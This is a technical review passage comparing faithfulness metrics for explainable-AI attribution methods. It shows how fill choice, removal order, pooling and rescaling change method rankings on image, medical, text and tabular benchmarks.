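In *An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods for Computer Vision*, Stassin, Englebert and colleagues looked for metrics similar enough to be redundant. They compared 14 metrics, including six for faithfulness, on nine attribution methods. They used 2,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-50 and a VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

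They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of method pairs that two metrics put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's correlation. For example, if two rankings of five methods agree on seven of the ten pairs, τ is 0.4 and Spearman's correlation can be 0.5.

No two faithfulness metrics had a correlation (τ) of 0.9, the threshold for redundancy, and no pair had a statistically significant correlation on all three networks. On the two ImageNet networks, the closest pair was faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, with a τ of 0.82 and 0.73. Both correlate attributions with drops in output, the first for random sets of pixels and the second for pixels removed in order. On CIFAR-10, the closest pair, with a τ of 0.79, was pixel flipping and selectivity, which removes patches instead of pixels. Some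 complexity and robustness metrics, however, were almost interchangeable.

The fill affected the rankings even within one metric. Stassin and colleagues repeated the tests on the ImageNet ResNet-50 with black, white and two kinds of random fill. Selectivity ranked the methods similarly each time, with every τ above 0.85, but for pixel flipping, some pairs of fills produced rankings with a τ below 0.2. The fill also changed the agreement between metrics. With a white fill, pixel flipping had a τ of −0.67 with a monotonicity score, which measures how steadily the output rises as the tester adds features. With one of the random fills, the τ was −0.01.

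The study also included three dummy maps that do not use the network: random numbers, a Sobel edge detector and a blob in the middle of the image. No faithfulness metric ranked all three near the bottom on every network. Pixel flipping and selectivity gave the random map a good rank on ResNet-50. The monotonicity score ranked the central blob best on one dataset and worst on the other.

A metric is not always wrong when it ranks a dummy well. Photographers tend to put the subject in the middle, so a central blob can mark pixels that the network really uses. Random numbers mark such pixels only by chance. They probably rank well under pixel flipping because the flipped pixels are scattered across the image. In tests by Balasubramanian and Feizi, scattered black squares disrupted a classifier more than a compact hole did.

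Stassin and colleagues advise using faithfulness metrics to compare methods that produce similar maps, such as several gradient methods, because sparse gradient maps usually score better than coarse ones regardless of their other merits.

### Satellite and medical images

Most of these metrics come from work on ordinary photographs, where an object usually stands out from a background. Klotz, Burgert and Demir (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI in Remote Sensing*, applied ten metrics and five attribution methods to three datasets of images taken from above, in which a class like forest can cover the whole image. They found that faithfulness metrics, like occlusion and LIME, depend heavily on the fill and on the spatial layout of the scene. Metrics for robustness and randomisation were more stable, but they test other properties, namely whether a map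 stays similar after small changes to the input and whether it changes when the tester scrambles the network.

*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) includes ten medical datasets as well as ImageNet. It scores 11 attribution methods on three architectures: a ResNet-50, a vision transformer and the image half of CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions. On ImageNet, the published averages over 5,000 images give these correlations between insertion and deletion:

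| Network | Correlation | Best on insertion | Best on deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | −0.15 | Grad-CAM | Guided Integrated Gradients |
| Vision transformer | 0.46 | Grad-CAM | Guided Integrated Gradients |
| CLIP | 0.19 | Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | IG-IDGI |

Guided Integrated Gradients and IG-IDGI are two refinements of Integrated Gradients. On all three networks, different methods score best on insertion and deletion. On ResNet-50, Grad-CAM, which produces coarse maps, ranks first on insertion (0.630) and last on deletion (0.165, against 0.038 for the best method; lower is better). Removing Grad-CAM raises the correlation between the two metrics from −0.15 to 0.14. Schinagl and colleagues found the same split between coarse and detailed maps on a ConvNeXt.

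The study's performance information curve, another test that restores pixels step by step, agrees more with insertion than with deletion. On ResNet-50, its ranking has a correlation of 0.68 with the insertion ranking and −0.38 with the deletion ranking.

The medical results vary even more. Two of the ten ResNet-50 networks assigned nearly every image to one class, so their rankings mean little. On the other eight, the correlation between insertion and deletion runs from −0.52 to 0.70:

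| Dataset | Type of image | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| OrganSMNIST | CT scans of organs, side view | 0.70 |
| BloodMNIST | blood cells | 0.69 |
| OrganCMNIST | CT scans of organs, front view | 0.58 |
| OrganAMNIST | CT scans of organs, cross-section | 0.37 |
| OctMNIST | retinal scans | 0.15 |
| PathMNIST | tissue samples | 0.01 |
| DermaMNIST | skin lesions | −0.19 |
| BreastMNIST | breast ultrasound | −0.52 |

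The architecture, the 11 methods and the metrics are the same throughout, so the difference comes from the images and what each network learned from them. The deletion test hardly worked for breast ultrasound. With ten of the 11 methods, the network's average output stayed above 0.7 as the top-ranked pixels were removed. That dataset also has only 156 test images.

### What pooled correlations can hide

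The eight medical correlations average 0.22, but almost none of the datasets has a correlation close to that. Someone who saw only the average might conclude that insertion and deletion are weakly related everywhere, when they agree fairly well on some datasets and contradict each other on others. Klein and colleagues found that the overall spread of ranks among faithfulness metrics was about the same for every architecture and dataset. However, an average over 11 metrics can stay stable even if the agreement between any two of them changes greatly.

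Averaging the scores before ranking can reverse the sign of a correlation. In LATEC's pooled image ranks, deletion has a correlation of 0.72 with monotonicity correlation, a metric that compares the size of each feature's attribution with how uncertain the output becomes when the tester randomises that feature. But when Klein and colleagues ranked the methods separately for each dataset and architecture, monotonicity correlation had a negative correlation with the deletion group.

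Pooling may also have exaggerated some of LATEC's conflicts. Three of the 17 methods compute their maps from a transformer's attention, so their scores come from the transformer alone, while the other methods' scores are averages over the transformer and two convolutional networks. If a metric tends to give higher or lower scores on transformers, all three attention methods move up or down its ranking together.

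The ranks of the three attention methods cluster. IROF, a version of deletion that removes whole image segments, ranks them in the last three places, while ROAD ranks them first, second and sixth. The correlation between IROF and ROAD is 0.04 across all 17 methods, but rises to 0.65 when the attention methods are excluded. The correlation between two other metrics, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate, also rises, from 0.26 to 0.65. This is closer to the results of Stassin and colleagues, who tested no attention methods.

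*Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* uses eight datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with 256 correctly classified images from each. For each attribution method, it correlates each pair of metrics across the images, then averages the correlations over the methods. Most pairs have low correlations, which suggests, according to the paper, that the metrics measure different properties.

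The same calculation gives high correlations between scores obtained with different fills. On ImageNet, deletion scores with a mean-colour fill correlate at 0.87 with those from a blur and at 0.85 with those from random values. For insertion, the figures are 0.89 and 0.54. The paper concludes that different versions of a metric are largely redundant and recommends choosing one fill in advance.

That conclusion does not apply to the ranking of methods. Suppose that every method scores 0.1 on an easily disrupted image and 0.6 on a sturdy one, give or take 0.02. The scores under two fills will then correlate almost perfectly across the images, even if the fills rank the methods in opposite orders. Stassin et al. and Picard et al. compared the rankings themselves and found that the fill could change them a great deal.

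The paper also reports strong negative correlations between MoRF and LeRF scores and suggests that computing one of the two is enough. These correlations have the same weaknesses as those from Tomsett and colleagues. Their meaning depends on whether the signs were aligned first, and easily disrupted images affect them. They therefore do not establish that the two orders rank the methods alike.

### Merging the rankings into one

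Faced with conflicting rankings, several benchmarks combine them. Meta-Rank treats each of its 26 cases as a contest. Let P be the share of cases in which method p ranks above method q. Duan and colleagues convert P to log-odds and look for scores κ whose differences match:

κₚ − κ_q = log(P / (1 − P))

A method that beats another in 20 of 26 cases should therefore score ln(20/6) ≈ 1.2 higher. Eight methods form 28 pairs, which gives 28 equations for eight unknown scores. These equations can rarely all hold at once, so the solution is usually a compromise. The published scores add up to zero, as they would if each method's score were its average log-odds against all eight methods, counting zero against itself.

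| Method | Meta-Rank score |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 2.32 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.07 |
| DeepLIFT | 1.08 |
| Gradient saliency | −0.05 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | −0.22 |
| Guided backpropagation | −0.26 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | −0.97 |
| Deconvolution | −3.97 |

Guided Grad-CAM multiplies the maps of Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation. Deconvolution is an older method that passes only positive signals back through the network.

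The gap between the top two methods is small, since a difference of 0.25 corresponds to winning about 56% of the cases. The gap at the bottom is harder to interpret. A method that loses 25 of 26 contests has log-odds of −3.2 (again assuming natural logarithms), so deconvolution can average −3.97 only if it lost every contest against at least one method. The log-odds for that pair are infinite, and any finite number that replaces them is arbitrary. That number also affects the other methods' scores, because one more win over deconvolution could raise a method's score more than several wins over a strong method.

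The leaderboard also depends on the mix of cases, and 10 of the 26 use satellite images. Averaging over a wide range of cases cancels only errors that differ from case to case, so it may not neutralise the bias from replacing pixels, though Duan and colleagues hope it will. If the replacement pixels favour the same kind of map on most networks, the merged ranking will favour it too.

LATEC reports the average and standard deviation of each method's rank over the 11 faithfulness metrics, so readers can see which methods the metrics rank differently. This is more informative than a single score, but pixel flipping, insertion and deletion rank methods so similarly that the average counts nearly the same ranking three times.

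The double counting is clearer in *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, where two of the six metrics have identical values for every method on ImageNet. Grad-CAM does very well on both and has the second-best average rank on ResNet-50. If the two metrics are counted as one, it falls to a tie for third.

A merged ranking can show which method does well under many tests, but it is no help in deciding which test to trust when they conflict. Instead of merging rankings, the symmetric relevance gain is an attempt to build a better test by combining the MoRF and LeRF curves before any methods are ranked.

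### Agreement across the benchmarks

The table shows the strongest and weakest agreement between metrics in each benchmark that compared them numerically. The figures are Spearman correlations between rankings of methods, except that those from Stassin and colleagues are Kendall's τ and those from *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* compare scores across images.

| Study | Metrics compared | Strongest agreement | Weakest agreement | Consistent groups |
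|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duan and colleagues | MoRF and LeRF on nine networks | no higher than 0.8 | below 0.6 | none |
| Klein and colleagues, images | 11 faithfulness metrics | 0.81, insertion and deletion | −0.74, ROAD and map-similarity sufficiency | pixel flipping, insertion and deletion |
| Stassin and colleagues | six faithfulness metrics | 0.82, faithfulness correlation and faithfulness estimate | −0.67, monotonicity and pixel flipping with a white fill | none on all three networks |
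| *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* | versions of one metric with different fills, on ImageNet | 0.92, IROF with mean colour and blur | 0.54, insertion with mean colour and random values | different fills of the same metric |
| *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* | insertion and deletion on ResNet-50 | 0.70, CT scans of organs | −0.52, breast ultrasound | insertion and the performance information curve, on ImageNet |

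Insertion and deletion rank attribution methods similarly in LATEC's pooled image ranks, but their rankings are nearly unrelated or opposite on several of the medical datasets. No two differently designed faithfulness metrics agree closely in every benchmark that tests both.

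## Ranking conflicts on text and tabular data

Faithfulness metrics also disagree on text and tabular data, partly for the same reasons as on images and partly for new ones. Text and tables look easier to test than images because a tester can delete a word or replace a table value with one from another row, without using black squares or blur.

### Three metrics on tabular classifiers

In *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023) compared three metrics on five tabular datasets. One was synthetic, and the others covered incomes, German credit applicants, spam emails and physical activity recorded by phone sensors. They trained a logistic regression and a three-layer neural network on each dataset.

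They computed attributions with DeepSHAP, Integrated Gradients and KernelSHAP, which approximates Shapley values from the model's inputs and outputs alone. They ran each method with four kinds of reference input: the median of every feature, a sample of the training data, the five most similar rows, or five rows from the opposite class. These 12 combinations and a set of random attributions gave 13 candidates to rank.

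The prediction gap adds noise to the top k features and averages the absolute change in the output. Ablation removes features in most-relevant-first (MoRF) order and records the model's performance. Bottleneck distance compares the overall geometric shape of each candidate's attributions with the others', and the candidate closest to the rest ranks highest.

Barr and colleagues conclude that the metrics show little consensus. Their lists of the best candidates show where the split lies:

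| Dataset | Best on prediction gap and on ablation | Best on bottleneck distance |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | DeepSHAP, opposite class | DeepSHAP, similar rows |
| German credit | KernelSHAP, training sample | DeepSHAP, opposite class |
| Incomes | DeepSHAP, opposite class | DeepSHAP, median |
| Spam | Integrated Gradients, opposite class | DeepSHAP, median |
| Activity | Integrated Gradients, opposite class | KernelSHAP, opposite class |

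The prediction gap and ablation rank the same three methods highest, in the same order, on all five datasets, although their full rankings differ more. Bottleneck distance has a different winner every time. But it measures how typical a set of attributions is, so a poor set will probably win if most of the candidates are poor, as Barr and colleagues acknowledge. Its disagreement with the other two metrics is therefore weak evidence that tests of faithfulness conflict.

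More seriously, the prediction gap's own rankings change with k and the type of noise. For Integrated Gradients on the spam network, which has 57 features, the opposite-class reference scored best for k up to 11, the training sample for k from 12 to 41, and the median after that. At one fixed k, random attributions scored better than those with the median reference under Gaussian noise, and a different way of perturbing the features gave a quite different order.

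Barr and colleagues also tested the metrics on sets of attributions whose order of quality was known. They took the exact attributions of a logistic regression and shuffled a growing share of them between rows, so that each set was worse than the last. Ablation scores followed this order. Bottleneck distance hardly changed until more than half of the rows were wrong, and the prediction gap did not follow the order at all. Evidently, two metrics can rank the same methods highest on real data even if one is much worse at detecting bad attributions.

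With tables, unlike images, testers must also decide what counts as one feature. A network usually receives a column such as occupation as a set of yes/no inputs, one for each category. Altering these inputs separately can produce a person with two occupations or none. Barr and colleagues found in one comparison that the ablation curves rose and fell when they treated the inputs separately, but fell much more steadily when they treated each column as a unit.

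### Attributions that keep more words

Chan, Kong and Liang reported conflicting preferences between metrics on text in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022). *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (2021) found that correlations between criteria, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were fairly low in some cases.

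Both of these criteria require the tester to choose how many words to remove. Two newer scores, soft sufficiency and soft comprehensiveness, avoid this choice by removing words at random. Let sᵢ be the attribution of word i, scaled between 0 and 1. Soft sufficiency keeps each word with probability sᵢ and measures how close the model's next-word probabilities stay to the original ones. Soft comprehensiveness removes each word with probability sᵢ and measures how far those probabilities move from the original ones. Higher is better for both scores.

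*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* points out that this design can reward a method for having larger attribution values, even if they contain no extra information about the model. The expected number of words kept is the sum of the attributions, so a method with larger values keeps more words in the sufficiency test and removes more in the comprehensiveness test, and either effect can raise its score.

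The paper's correction raises every attribution to a power α, which it chooses separately for each method and input so that the average equals a target share π:

(1/m) · Σ sᵢ^α = π, summed over the m words

This preserves the order of the words but makes every method keep the same expected share. The tester repeats the calculation for 19 values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and takes the area under the resulting curve.

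Suppose a review has four words and only the first affects the output. Both soft scores then equal the probability s₁. Method A singles out the decisive word, while method B gives the same value to an irrelevant one.

| Attributions | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Word 4 | Average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.64 |
| B, original | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
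| A, corrected (α = ½) | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| B, corrected (α = 2) | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 |

B ranks above A at first only because it keeps 70% of the words on average, while A keeps 28%. When both keep 50%, A ranks higher.

The same thing happened with real attributions. The paper scored eight methods on IMDb film reviews, using Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B. Value Zeroing blanks out one word at a time and measures the effect. Grad-ELLM, the paper's own method, combines gradients with the model's attention weights. The ranks are for soft sufficiency.

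| Method | Expected words kept, original | Original rank | Corrected rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 1 | 3 |
| Random attributions | 80 | 2 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 18 | 3 | 4 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 4.5 | 5 |
| Gradient saliency | 21 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Gradient times input | 19 | 6 | 6 |
| Attention | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| Value Zeroing | 8 | 8 | 2 |

The original and corrected rankings have a correlation of −0.43. Random attributions fall from second place to last, and the two lowest-ranked methods become the two highest. Part of the change may come from averaging over many values of π, since the original score uses only one level of removal for each method. But the original ranking has a correlation of 0.83 with the number of words kept, as the explanation predicts.

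The two soft scores still disagree after the correction. Averaged over five datasets, Grad-ELLM ranks first of nine methods on corrected comprehensiveness but seventh on corrected sufficiency, both on Llama and on another language model, Mistral. The four-feature counterexample showed that the ordinary versions of these scores can conflict even without such a flaw. Random attributions also don't always rank last on corrected comprehensiveness. On the IMDb reviews with Llama, they rank above four gradient-based methods.

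### Deleting words or replacing them

On images, changing the fill sometimes reversed the ranking and sometimes only changed the size of the scores. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) studied whether the fill affects the ranking on text, using seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They compared attention with gradient attributions on four English datasets: short film reviews (SST-2), long film reviews (IMDb), sentence pairs where the model judges whether one follows from the other (e-SNLI), and news topics.

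They kept the top 20% of tokens (words or pieces of words) and either deleted the rest or replaced them with tokens from other examples, leaving out replacements that would suggest a label. They then did the same with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the attribution beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, switching from deletion to replacement moved the win rate across 55%, the level that Basu and Chakraborty treat as positive evidence. They highlight gaps of 8 to 44 percentage points between the two operations, but only 6 of the 21 comparisons on shorter texts have a gap of at least 8 points in either direction, and the median gap is 1.7 points.

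Whether deletion or replacement gives higher win rates also depends on the length of the text. Deletion gave higher win rates in two-thirds of the comparisons on shorter texts, but on long reviews replacement did so for four of the seven models. For Llama-3.1, attention's win rate on long reviews rose from 52.5% with deletion to 75.3% with replacement. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that deleting most of a long review leaves a badly damaged text, whereas replacement preserves its length.

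The choice of operation and other details of the test can also change which method wins. The table shows four such reversals from the paper.

| Model and data | Version of the test | Attention | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, e-SNLI | deletion | 86.4% | 83.7% |
| | replacement | 42.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | deletion | 59.8% | 52.8% |
| | "unknown word" marker | 12.9% | 22.0% |
| GPT-2, German comments | top 10% kept | 47.2% | 54.5% |
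| | top 50% kept | 66.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | standard prompt | 72.7% | 62.0% |
| | minimal prompt | 43.4% | 55.2% |

The first reversal is the most convincing. Replacement hardly affects the gradient method's win rate but halves attention's, so the two methods must have selected tokens that are affected differently by the surrounding text. The other three reversals concern GPT-2, a model from 2019. The "unknown word" marker made its output degenerate. It also classified only 52% of the reviews correctly with one prompt and 59% with the other, where guessing gives 50%, so there may have been little reasoning for either method to explain.

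In most of these comparisons, switching between deletion and replacement changes the size of the scores but doesn't reverse the order of the two methods. On the short film reviews, attention generally beat the gradient method under both operations. For Llama-3.1 on e-SNLI, the gradient method won under both, by 97.2% to 85.2% and by 90.1% to 74.0%. Two methods have only two possible orders, so this is a weak test of how stable a longer ranking would be.

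### Scores with different attainable ranges

A score of 0.25 can be close to the best possible for one model and poor for another. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, demonstrate this with two linear models whose four inputs are all 1:

f₁ = 0.2x₁ + 0.3x₂ + 0.1x₃ + 0.4x₄

f₂ = 0.1x₂ + 0.7x₃ + 0.2x₄

Both models output 1, and their exact attributions are the weights. Removing features in MoRF order gives these attributions an AOPC of 0.75 on f₁ and 0.90 on f₂, excluding the step with nothing removed. The AOPC is higher on f₂ only because f₂ relies mainly on one feature.

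The remedy is to find the lowest and highest AOPC that any order of removal could achieve for a given model and input, and rescale the score to that range:

Normalized AOPC = (AOPC − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

The exact attributions now score 1 on both models. Trying every order is impossible for long texts, so Edin and colleagues use a search that extends only the most promising partial orders.

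For a single model and input, this rescaling cannot change the order of the attribution methods, because it subtracts the same number from every score and divides by the same positive number. It can change the order of their averages across inputs, because inputs with a narrow range gain weight. Suppose the attainable range is 0 to 0.8 on one text and 0 to 0.2 on another. Method A scores 0.60 and 0.05, and method B scores 0.50 and 0.12. A has the higher raw average, 0.325 against 0.31. After rescaling, A scores 0.75 and 0.25 and B scores 0.625 and 0.60, so B has the higher average, 0.61 against 0.50.

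Edin and colleagues used eight attribution methods and twelve text classifiers to test how much this matters. They call AOPC in MoRF order "comprehensiveness" and AOPC in LeRF order "sufficiency". The table gives Kendall's τ between the rankings before and after rescaling.

| Dataset | Models, comprehensiveness | Models, sufficiency | Methods, comprehensiveness | Methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
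| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDb | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

The main finding is that rescaling can drastically change the rankings of models, which casts doubt on eleven published studies that compared AOPC between models. The rankings of attribution methods changed much less, and Edin and colleagues consider rescaling unnecessary for comparing methods on one model. But a τ of 0.81 means that about one pair of methods in ten switched places, so rescaling could change which method ranks first when scores are close.

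Rescaling also does not remove the effects of unfamiliar input. *Robust Infidelity* (2023) warns that text classifiers, even those with the same architecture, respond differently to partly masked sentences, and advises against comparing them with scores that assume a consistent response.

Averaging over datasets can create a conflict in the same way as averaging over inputs. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* also reports deletion and insertion scores for Llama on three datasets. Value Zeroing is best on both scores for the two sets of film reviews, and DeepLIFT is best on both for BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about short passages. Both metrics therefore rank the same method first on each dataset, but in the averages over all three, Value Zeroing is best on deletion and DeepLIFT is best on insertion.

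Grad-ELLM's first place on corrected comprehensiveness with Llama also depends on BoolQ. The methods score between 1.56 and 2.40 on BoolQ but never above 0.82 on the other four datasets, so BoolQ largely determines the average. Without it, Grad-ELLM drops to fourth and Value Zeroing rises from eighth to first.

### Causes shared with images and causes specific to text and tables

For images, text and tabular data, rankings depend on how many features are removed and what replaces them. Deleting part of a text requires no replacement, but it shortens the input, which can make it as unlike the training data as a half-black photograph.

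On images, occlusion's resemblance to region perturbation helped it under that metric. *Are Interpretations Fairly Evaluated?* (2020) found a similar effect on three text datasets, where an attribution method has a built-in advantage when its definition matches the metric.

Interactions between features probably matter here too, though the evidence is less direct. On AG News, the search for the attainable range had to keep 1,000 partial orders instead of the usual five. Edin and colleagues suspect that some words affect the output only when removed together, but they did not test this.

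None of these experiments retrained a model on the altered inputs, so they provide no evidence about learned leakage through the mask. The effects of prompt wording and of splitting a column into yes/no inputs have no obvious counterpart in the image studies. The retained-words problem is also new, but it comes from the soft scores rather than from language, so a test that hid pixels with probabilities set by their attributions would have the same flaw.

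## Scores that combine both removal orders

In *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024) ranked three attribution methods in both removal orders, using two ways to fill the removed region. One copies the missing region from a random training image. The other uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to paint in something that matches the surroundings.

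| Rank | Training image, MoRF | Training image, LeRF | Diffusion, MoRF | Diffusion, LeRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated Gradients | Relevance propagation | Relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients |
| 2 | Relevance propagation | Saliency | Saliency | Relevance propagation |
| 3 | Saliency | Integrated Gradients | Integrated Gradients | Saliency |

Changing only the removal order or only the fill moves Integrated Gradients from one end of the ranking to the other. Relevance propagation stays above saliency throughout, so the rank correlation is −0.5 rather than −1. Changing both restores the original ranking.

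### How long the original class survives

To explain this pattern, Blücher and colleagues measured how well a classifier copes with each fill. They removed regions in random order, recorded the probability of the class that the classifier had originally predicted, and averaged the area under the curve over many random orders:

R = average over random orders of the area under the output curve

They call R the Reference-Out-of-Model-Scope score, or R-OMS. A high R means that the classifier still recognizes the original class after many regions have been removed. The calculation uses no attribution method, so R depends only on the fill, the regions and the classifier. R tracks the original class because a fill can make the classifier confident of a different one, such as a checkerboard.

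The choice of fill affected R most, with a variation of 0.188, followed by the number of regions (0.074), the network (0.055) and the shape of the regions (0.037). Filling regions by diffusion gave the highest values. Patches from training images gave low values, probably because they look natural but contradict the rest of the picture. Two ResNet50s responded differently to patches of constant colour. One stayed confident even when most of the image was missing, and Blücher and colleagues think it learned to ignore such patches from training on heavily altered images.

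They treat a high R as a sign that the classifier's output is reliable. But R can also be high because the fill puts evidence back, like the generative model that paints new snow behind a husky. One of their checks suggests that this was not a large problem for diffusion. On a vision transformer, which can skip patches without any fill, the curve for diffusion was close to the curve for skipping. If diffusion had restored much of the evidence, its curve should have been clearly higher.

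### Why each removal order works best at one end of the scale

The main experiment used 40 test set-ups, which combined five fills, four numbers of regions (from 25 to 5,000) and the two ResNet50s. In each set-up, Blücher and colleagues ranked six attribution methods and a random order on 100 ImageNet images. The set-ups produced 17 different rankings under MoRF and 23 under LeRF, so someone who wanted to promote a method could look for a set-up that favoured it.

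Sorting the set-ups by R showed that the MoRF rankings agreed completely when R was high. The LeRF rankings were most consistent at medium values, although the top methods also agreed when R was low. When R was very low, the random order beat established methods in both tests.

This happens because the two tests leave different amounts of room to improve on a random order, which has the same average area, R, in both. The output is a probability, so the area must lie between 0 and 1. A method can therefore beat the random order by at most R under MoRF, where a lower area is better, and by at most 1 − R under LeRF, where a higher area is better. If R is 0.2, the largest possible gains are 0.2 under MoRF and 0.8 under LeRF.

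The measurements fit this account. The average distance between the methods' curves correlated with R at 0.88 under MoRF and −0.92 under LeRF. The fills that separate the methods best are therefore the ones the classifier handles best under MoRF and worst under LeRF, so a medium R is a compromise.

In the table above, the two favourable combinations are diffusion with MoRF and training images with LeRF. Both rank relevance propagation first, saliency second and Integrated Gradients third.

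### The symmetric relevance gain

Meta-Rank, the benchmark by Duan and colleagues, merges rankings after each test has produced one. Blücher and colleagues instead combine the two areas into a single score before they rank anything. They first express each area as a gain over the random order:

MoRF gain = R − MoRF area

LeRF gain = LeRF area − R

Adding the two gives the symmetric relevance gain:

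Gain = LeRF area − MoRF area

R cancels, and a random order scores zero on average. One equation in the paper reverses the good directions, but the paper's diagram and these formulas follow the usual convention.

| | MoRF gain | LeRF gain | Symmetric gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rankings across the 40 set-ups | 17 | 23 | 7 |
| Variance of relevance propagation's score | 0.0110 | 0.0128 | 0.0005 |

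The seven remaining rankings differ only in the order of neighbouring, low-ranked methods. The two gains also offset each other closely. Their sum varies so little across the set-ups that their correlation must be about −0.98.

R is the same for every method in a set-up, so subtracting it from the MoRF or LeRF scores doesn't change the rankings, and cancelling it cannot make them more consistent. A more likely explanation is that the methods' scores spread out more in whichever test has more room, and that test then dominates the difference. The symmetric gain mostly follows MoRF with a diffusion fill and LeRF with patches from training images, which are the two combinations that agree.

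This procedure would not remove a bias that all 40 set-ups share. In every set-up, for instance, Blücher and colleagues averaged the pixel attributions within each region. In their final benchmark, plain saliency scored 0.25 and Integrated Gradients 0.23, which surprised them because Integrated Gradients has the stronger theoretical basis. They suspect that averaging gradients over a region is enough to give saliency a clear signal.

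### What the difference rewards

If both tests use the same fill and run to the end, the LeRF area equals the insertion area, so the symmetric gain is insertion minus deletion. *Poly-CAM* (2022) had already proposed this difference as a combined score, on the grounds that a good map should do well on both tests.

On an additive model, insertion and deletion add up to a constant, so their difference ranks methods exactly as each score does alone. Combining them therefore matters only when features interact, and it handles interacting pairs in a simple way. Suppose features i and j are at positions pᵢ and pⱼ in a method's order, with i first, and contribute an extra amount h only when both are present. This amount is present at the last n + 1 − pⱼ points of the insertion curve and at the first pᵢ points of the deletion curve. It therefore adds the following to the difference between the two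 averages:

h · (n + 1 − pᵢ − pⱼ) / (n + 1)

The result would be the same if each feature were worth an extra h/2 on its own. Shapley values also split h this way, so if a model has no interactions among three or more features, the exact Shapley order gets the best possible symmetric gain. In the earlier example of three features with an overlap, the Shapley order won on deletion and lost on insertion. It wins on the difference between the two scores, by 0.625 to 0.5.

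That guarantee no longer holds for larger groups of interacting features. But for pairs, the symmetric gain is not just an arbitrary compromise, because it corresponds to a known way of sharing credit.

In *Evaluate with the Inverse*, Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025) extend the idea to other metrics. They score an attribution, reverse the order of its features, score it again and subtract one score from the other. For the version of pixel flipping they tested, the result is insertion minus deletion with a zero fill. A difference near zero means that the method's order is about as good as its reverse, and so probably no better than average.

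Eiras-Franco and colleagues want the combined score to preserve the original score's ranking, whereas Blücher and colleagues want it to correct that ranking. On a small tabular dataset with ten features, Eiras-Franco and colleagues tested all 3,628,800 possible feature orders. The combined score ranked 85% of pairs the same way as the original score and reversed the rest. The experiment cannot show whether these reversals were corrections or new errors.

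They also tested reliability, meaning whether scores and rankings stay the same after a small disturbance and change after a severe one. On ImageNet, pixel flipping scored 0.849 out of 1 when they subtracted the reversed attribution and 0.634 when they subtracted a random one. A single random attribution is a weak baseline because it adds noise. For faithfulness correlation, which varies widely between runs, subtracting the reversed attribution was barely better than subtracting a random one.

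### More methods and more fills

Picard and colleagues repeated the test of the symmetric gain on a ResNet50 with 12 attribution methods, 10 fills and 14,000 explanations. The ranking of the methods still changed with the fill. They say the gain is as unstable as deletion and insertion, although in their main experiments only the deletion ranking was unstable on this network. They show the rankings in a chart without a measure of agreement, so it is unclear how much the gain helped.

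Picard and colleagues blame the original choice of fills, none of which, in their view, removes much information. This seems at odds with the low R of the training-image patches because the two groups measure removal differently. R falls whenever the original class becomes less likely. Picard and colleagues measure how far the raw scores of all the classes fall, and a patch from another photograph can lower one class's score while raising another's.

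The choice of attribution methods may matter as well. The six methods in the 40 set-ups all rely on gradients or relevance propagation, and none uses masked images. Methods that do, such as occlusion, need a fill of their own. In their appendix, Blücher and colleagues show that the symmetric gain can depend heavily on this fill. They computed Shapley values with four fills and tested each version with each fill. The table shows the results for two of the four test fills.

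| Fill used to compute the Shapley values | Rank, tested with mean colour | Rank, tested with inpainting |
|---|---|---|
| Mean colour | 1 | 4 |
| Training image | 2 | 2 |
| One colour from the image | 3 | 3 |
| Inpainting from nearby pixels | 4 | 1 |

The correlation between the two rankings is −0.8, even though both use the symmetric gain. In each ranking, the method with the same fill as the test comes first and the one with the other test's fill comes last. Blücher and colleagues acknowledge the advantage of matching fills, but point out that even the worst-matched Shapley values scored 0.40, above relevance propagation at 0.35. The gain can therefore separate very different methods, but it still favours the version of a method whose fill matches the test's.

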